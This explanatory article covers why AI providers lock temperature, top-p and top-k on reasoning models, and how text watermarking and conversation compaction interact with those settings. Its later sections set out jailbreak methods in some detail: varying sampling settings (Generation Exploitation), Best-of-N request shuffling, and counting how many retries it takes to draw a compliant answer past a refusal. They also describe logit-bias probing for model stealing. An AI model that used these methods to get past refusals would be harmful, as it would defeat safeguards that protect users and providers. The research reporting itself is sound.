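Long conversations eventually fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Many programs therefore compact them by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic expects compaction to be the most common reason existing software needs changes.

Compaction can fail the check if the program keeps old thinking blocks. OpenRouter explains that a program can safely send just a summary and a new question, because no old thinking blocks remain. If it also keeps the last few turns word for word, their thinking blocks follow a different history and may fail. On 14 September Anthropic began testing its own compaction feature, which can keep the reasoning in those recent turns valid, but only if Anthropic's API writes the summary.

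Programs that insert a temporary reminder and later delete it, or change the available tools partway through, also fail the check. Anthropic has added ways to do both without editing earlier messages. Removing a password or personal data is harder, because Claude may have repeated it in reasoning that the developer can't read. Anthropic tells developers to delete every thinking block that follows the secret's first appearance, and Claude then continues without that reasoning.

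Dropping blocks keeps a program running, but Claude may have to work out its plan again, which takes more time and output tokens. Anthropic recommends dropping them only as a stopgap. Companies that sell tools for use with customers' own accounts may also find that a tool works on the company's older account but fails on a customer's new one.

Developers who only add to the end of a conversation don't need to change anything, and they already had a financial reason to work this way. Input to Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million tokens, or $0.25 if the API has recently processed the same text and can reuse it. With a 500,000-token history, an edit near the beginning raises the input cost of the next request from about 13 cents to about $5.

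## Fixed temperature, top-p and top-k

Locked thinking blocks limit what a developer can send to a model. Providers have also fixed the settings for the random draw that picks each token of the reply. OpenAI began doing this with its first reasoning model in 2024, and by autumn 2026 recent Claude and Gemini models sampled only at settings that Anthropic and Google had chosen.

| Date | Model | What changed | Known public reason |
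|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | Temperature and top-p fixed at 1 | None |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1, on DeepSeek's own API | Temperature and top-p accepted but ignored | None |
| May 2025 | All Claude models | Default top-p lowered from 0.999 to 0.99 | Better answers, fewer tool errors |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Temperature and top-p no longer allowed together | None |
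| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Temperature of 1 strongly recommended | Looping and weaker reasoning at lower values |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Non-default temperature, top-p and top-k rejected | None |
| May and June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Same as Opus 4.7 | None |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite | All three settings ignored | Better results |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | All three settings can return an error | None |

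### OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI

When OpenAI released o1-preview, it fixed temperature and top-p at 1 and allowed only one answer per request. Since GPT-5.1, developers have been able to change both settings on some models by turning reasoning off. The same rule applies to log probabilities.

Temperature affects every token a model writes, including its hidden reasoning. A developer who lowered it to get a steadier answer would also change thousands of reasoning tokens that they couldn't see. Providers therefore have an engineering reason to fix the setting on reasoning models, although OpenAI hasn't given this reason in its guides.

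DeepSeek's API accepted temperature and top-p for R1 but ignored them, so that existing programs would keep working. People who ran R1 themselves could choose any temperature, and DeepSeek recommended about 0.6 to prevent endless repetition and incoherent text. xAI was less restrictive with its reasoning model grok-4, which rejected repetition penalties and stop sequences but still allowed developers to set the temperature.

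### Claude from Opus 4.1 to Haiku 5.5

*Temperature, Top-P, and Why Neither Knob Is the One You Want* explains that Claude's temperature scale runs from 0 to 1, with a default of 1. Developers could therefore make Claude less random than the default, but not more random. OpenAI's scale goes up to 2.

Anthropic first restricted temperature, top-p and top-k in extended thinking mode. AWS's *Extended thinking* lists changes to all three as incompatible with that mode. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic made an exception for top-p values between 0.95 and 1. The same day, it lowered the default top-p for all models from 0.999 to 0.99 and told developers how to restore the old value.

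On 5 August 2025, Anthropic stopped accepting temperature and top-p in the same request, starting with Opus 4.1. It applied the rule to Sonnet 4.5 as well and warned developers moving from Sonnet 3.7 that their old code would fail. OpenAI recommends against setting both but does not enforce this. Most developers lost little, since they could still adjust either setting alone.

Anthropic removed that choice with Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. In August, Anthropic also removed the three settings from the main methods of its Python SDK, although several older Claude models still accepted them. The release notes don't explain any of the restrictions from Opus 4.1 onwards.

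### Gemini from advice to ignored settings

In *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, published on 25 November 2025, Google began by strongly recommending that developers leave the temperature at 1 (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025). Google explained in its developer guide that it had optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for that value. Lower values could make the model loop or perform worse, particularly on complex mathematics. Earlier Gemini models, by contrast, had often benefited from a different temperature.

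Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* extended the advice to top-p and top-k and to every Gemini 3 model. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives the reason that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results". Google Cloud doesn't say whether the sampling adapts to the text or stays at the default.

Some users wanted the settings back. In the forum thread *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, one user argued that 3.5 Flash was unsuitable for long chats because they need a lower temperature and top-p. Another replied that developers could still change both settings through the API. Google had apparently removed them only from its own interface at that point.

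In July 2026, Google stopped letting users control temperature, top-p and top-k through the API too, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. The API ignores these settings on both models, and Google plans to return an error for them in future generations. The API still ignores them on the next Flash model, according to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*, but it rejects penalties that make repeated tokens less likely and requests for several answers at once.

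An ignored setting is harder to notice than an error because the program keeps running. If it asks for a temperature of zero, it gets more varied answers, and its developer may find out only when the results stop matching. For more predictable output, Google suggests a system instruction with explicit rules, and Google Cloud suggests adjusting the thinking level or using structured outputs. A good instruction can make one answer much more likely and a schema can limit the options, but the model still chooses at random from the remaining options.

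Losing these controls matters most in tasks with one right answer. Suppose a model sorts customer messages into categories and gives the correct category for one message a probability of 90%. At a temperature of zero it always picks that category, but at a temperature of 1 it gets the message wrong one time in ten. If the developer asks five times and takes the majority answer, accuracy on that message rises to 99.1%, at five times the cost.

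*Temperature, Top-P, and Why Neither Knob Is the One You Want* attributes most bad output to problems in the prompt, such as missing context or unclear instructions. If that's right, most developers lose little when they can no longer change these settings.

### Why a low temperature can cause loops

Once a text starts repeating itself, further repetition often becomes the most likely continuation. Suppose a model has repeated a line of reasoning and has a 70% chance of repeating it each time. At a temperature of 1, the chance of ten more repetitions is 2.8%. At 0.5, the 70% becomes 84.5%, and the chance of ten more rises to 18.5%. At zero, the model keeps repeating the line indefinitely. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable to this because they write so many tokens before they answer.

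DeepSeek's advice for R1 suggests that the problem is real, since people could already read the model's logits and the warning did nothing to hide them. But DeepSeek recommended a temperature of 0.6, well below the value Google recommends for Gemini 3, so the right temperature evidently depends on how a developer trained the model.

The risk of looping is a better reason to warn developers about low temperatures than to ignore the setting. A request for a one-word category with little or no reasoning has almost no risk of looping, so Google could have kept low temperatures available for such requests. It may have preferred a single configuration that was easier to test and support.

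### How the watermark uses the random draw

Anthropic may also have fixed the settings because of its text watermark, which changes how the software picks each token. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

Raschka explains in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* that the software combines a secret key with the previous four words to produce the random numbers used to choose each word. The same key and words always produce the same numbers, so someone with the key can recalculate them later. The model's probabilities don't change, and Anthropic doesn't have to retrain the model.

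SynthID-Text uses these numbers to choose between candidate tokens. In the simplest version, the software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities. It uses the key and the preceding words to assign every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and the software breaks ties at random. If both candidates are the same token, that token wins whatever its number.

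To check a text, the key's holder works out how many of its tokens have a 1. In unmarked text, about half do. If the two candidates differ, the chance that at least one has a 1 is three-quarters, so in marked text the expected share is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}{4}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $\sum_i p_i^2$ is the chance that both candidates are the same.

In an example from Anthropic, a sentence about cold weather could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". If each has a probability of 50%, then in 62.5% of cases the winning word has a 1. If the model is certain of the next word, that share stays at 50% and the position carries no mark. The watermark is therefore weaker in code, factual statements and text Claude has only proofread. Short passages are also hard to check because they contain few choices.

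A lower temperature makes the model more certain of its choices, which weakens the mark. The effect is large even in the three-token example of "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well":

| Temperature | Expected share of 1s | Tokens needed to detect the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | No mark to detect |
| 0.5 | 51.0% | 22,500 |
| 1 | 56.8% | 480 |

The last column assumes that every token in the text has the same three-way choice, and that detection requires an excess of 1s three times its standard error. The published method runs many rounds of the contest, which strengthens the mark, but it still depends on having more than one plausible token. Low values of top-p and top-k also weaken the mark because they remove candidates before the contest begins.

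Claude users could change the temperature from its default only by lowering it. This explains why Anthropic warns that the watermark may fail at non-default settings on Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic gives no such warning for the other models on its list, which were all released with or after Opus 4.7.

### Whether the watermark explains the lock

The warnings stop exactly at the point where Anthropic began to reject changed settings. They would stop there whatever Anthropic's motive, because a model that always samples at the default settings can't run at one that weakens its watermark. The list therefore shows that fixing the settings helps the watermark, but not that Anthropic fixed them for that purpose.

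The dates don't settle the question either. Opus 4.7 came out almost four months before Anthropic announced the watermark, and Anthropic did not report that its text carried the mark until 3 November 2026. But the EU had adopted the AI Act in 2024, so Anthropic had plenty of time to prepare for its marking rules, and a model designed in early 2026 would still be in use when those rules took effect.

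The watermark is a plausible reason for the restriction on Opus 4.7, but Anthropic mentions no connection in its release notes or its watermark announcement. The watermark poorly explains the Opus 4.1 rule, because developers could still set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly every choice that a watermark relies on.

Google's case is similar. Its DeepMind division published the watermarking method, and Gemini 3.6 Flash began ignoring the settings shortly before the EU's marking rules took effect on 2 August 2026. However, Google's guides cite only answer quality, a reason Google had been giving since November 2025.

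Watermarking explains Anthropic's lock on these settings better than defence against jailbreaks does. An attacker who repeats a request wants varied answers, and Claude's default temperature was already the highest allowed.

### The price of another draw

A lock at 1 does take something from attackers on APIs whose scale goes up to 2. Suppose a model either refuses, with a logit of 4, or complies, with a logit of 0. Its chance of complying at temperature $T$ is

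$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4/T}}$$

and the number of attempts that gives an even chance of at least one success is $\ln 0.5 / \ln(1-p)$, rounded up.

| Temperature | Chance of complying | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.034% | 2,067 | 8,932 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 39 | 166 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 6 | 24 |

Fixing the temperature at 1 thus raises the number of attempts from 6 to 39. At Gemini 3.6 Flash's price of $7.50 per million output tokens, 39 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost 29 cents, compared with less than 5 cents for six. The actual cost would be lower because refusals are usually short.

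The difference grows as refusal becomes more likely. With a gap of 8 between the two logits, it takes 39 attempts at a temperature of 2 to have an even chance of at least one compliant response, and 2,067 at a temperature of 1. When compliance is unlikely at both temperatures, fixing the temperature at 1 instead of 2 multiplies the number of attempts needed by about $e^{g/2}$, where $g$ is the gap.

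These figures overstate how much a high temperature helps an attacker, because it applies to the whole answer. A model that opens with "Sure" at a temperature of 2 may go on to write nonsense. The attacker could avoid this by requesting one token at a temperature of 2, then prefilling that token and generating the rest at a temperature of 1. But an attacker who can prefill an answer doesn't need the high temperature, because they can write "Sure" themselves.

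The lock also affects developers who used low temperatures. In this example, the model would comply with a harmful request about once in 3,000 attempts at a temperature of 0.5, but about once in 56 at the fixed temperature of 1. Users of a product that used to run at 0.5 could then get a harmful answer by pressing "retry" a few dozen times. Claude's lock has only this second effect, because Claude never allowed temperatures above 1.

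Top-p may be an exception. At the default of 0.99, the software keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 99%. A refusal at 98.2% falls short of that, so compliance can still be sampled. If the gap between the logits were 5 instead of 4, the refusal would have a probability of 99.3%, and the software would remove compliance, so no number of attempts would produce it. With the same gap at the old default of 0.999, compliance could still be sampled, and 104 attempts would give an even chance of getting it.

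Attackers could raise top-p again on older Claude models, but not on Opus 4.7 and later. If Anthropic has kept the default at 0.99, the fixed setting prevents a very unlikely opening from replacing a firm refusal. Anthropic lowered the default to improve answers, so this protection may be a side effect. It is also limited, because a model can begin an answer in many ways, it can change course later, and rewording the request changes the probabilities.

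Watermarking could also make repeating a request less useful to an attacker. After many rounds of the SynthID-Text contest, the key and the preceding words almost determine which token wins. If "Sure" lost the first time, it would lose again each time the attacker sent the same request. A provider can avoid this by leaving out the watermark when the same preceding words recur. Anthropic hasn't explained how it handles identical requests. An attacker can also change the wording, as most attacks already do.

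### Attacks on sampling settings in open models

The best-known attack that exploits sampling settings targets open-weight models, where nobody can lock those settings. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* and tested 11 models from the Llama 2, Vicuna, Falcon and MPT families. *JailbreakRadar* calls the method Generation Exploitation.

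The researchers tried 20 temperatures from 0.05 to 1, 20 values of top-p and nine of top-k, and kept the most harmful answer to each request. They also left out the system prompt, which for some models included safety instructions. The success rate rose from as low as 0% to more than 95%, and the attack used about a thirtieth of the computation of the leading attacks at the time.

None of these temperatures was above 1, so the attack didn't depend on unusually random text. Its success reflects both the changed settings and the repeated attempts, because trying 49 settings gives the attacker 49 attempts. If a request succeeded 6% of the time at one fixed setting, at least one of 49 independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The experiment shows that a model can look safe at its default setting and fail under repeated testing, but it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from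 changing the settings.

The same method succeeded on only 7% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. Huang and colleagues thought OpenAI's more thorough safety training might explain the difference.

They also tried to defend against the attack by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers generated at many different settings, which reduced the success rate from 95% to 69%. Qi and colleagues' recovery training wasn't designed for sampling attacks, but it produced a larger reduction on the same model, cutting the success of varied sampling by about four-fifths. However, the two tests used different requests and judges.

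A provider that locks the settings gains a smaller advantage. It has to test the model's refusals at only one temperature, one top-p and one top-k, and customers can't switch to a combination that nobody tested. The provider still has to repeat each test many times, because a request that succeeds 2% of the time will usually be refused in a single test.

### Best-of-N and newer attacks

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* varies the request instead of the settings by shuffling letters within words, randomly changing capitalization and replacing some characters. It tried up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 harmful requests and succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

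The success rate rose in a regular way as the number of versions, $N$, increased:

$$-\ln(\text{success rate}) \approx a N^{-b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers fitted to each model. If $b$ were 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts would halve the left-hand side. A success rate of 25% would then rise to 50%, and another tenfold increase in attempts would raise it to 71%. The success rate keeps rising, but each gain takes far more attempts than the last.

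The Best-of-N attack worked better at temperature 1 than at 0, especially on Gemini Pro. OpenAI fixed o1-preview at 1, and Claude's locked default is also 1, so providers have standardised on the value that favours the attack. Locking the temperature at 0 would have done more against the attack on Gemini, but it would also have caused the looping that Google warns about and left almost no randomness for embedding a watermark.

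*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that repeating a request at a normal temperature still helps attackers. A reasoning model also produces new hidden reasoning on each try, which may lead to a different decision about whether to comply.

Attackers can also rewrite a prompt instead of repeating it. Opus 4.8 rejects changed sampling settings, but Franco's rewriting attacks still sometimes succeeded on it, usually within one or two rewrites. Attackers have little use for temperature control if two different prompts work better than dozens of copies of the same one.

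The calculation leaves out the risk an attacker takes by making a very large number of attempts. A provider can limit how fast an account sends requests, or close the account after too many harmful ones. If a fixed temperature forces an attacker to send 39 requests instead of 6, the provider gets 33 more chances to notice the attack, though this matters much less if the attacker has many accounts.

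### Model stealing and distillation at a fixed temperature

In principle, a fixed temperature does much more to prevent model stealing. Suppose an attacker uses logit bias to make only two tokens possible and wants to measure the gap between their logits. At a temperature of zero, a binary search narrows the range of possible values for the gap from 100 to 0.01 in 14 requests.

At a temperature of 1, the attacker has to draw many samples to find the bias at which each of two tokens comes out half the time. After $N$ draws near that point, the estimated gap between their logits has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{N}$, so reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 40,000 draws for one pair of tokens. But fixing the temperature is mostly redundant as a protection, because the measurement needs logit bias, which Claude never offered and OpenAI left out of its earlier reasoning models.

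Distillers lose almost nothing when sampling settings are fixed at their defaults, because the defaults barely distort the probabilities that a student model learns from. Google won't return several answers at once, so a distiller must resend the question for each one, which adds few input tokens when questions are short.

The watermark might help a provider recognise its own text in a rival's training data, because the mark can be detected with more confidence when there is more text. It wouldn't identify the account that collected the data, since Anthropic says the mark contains no information about the user or the organisation.
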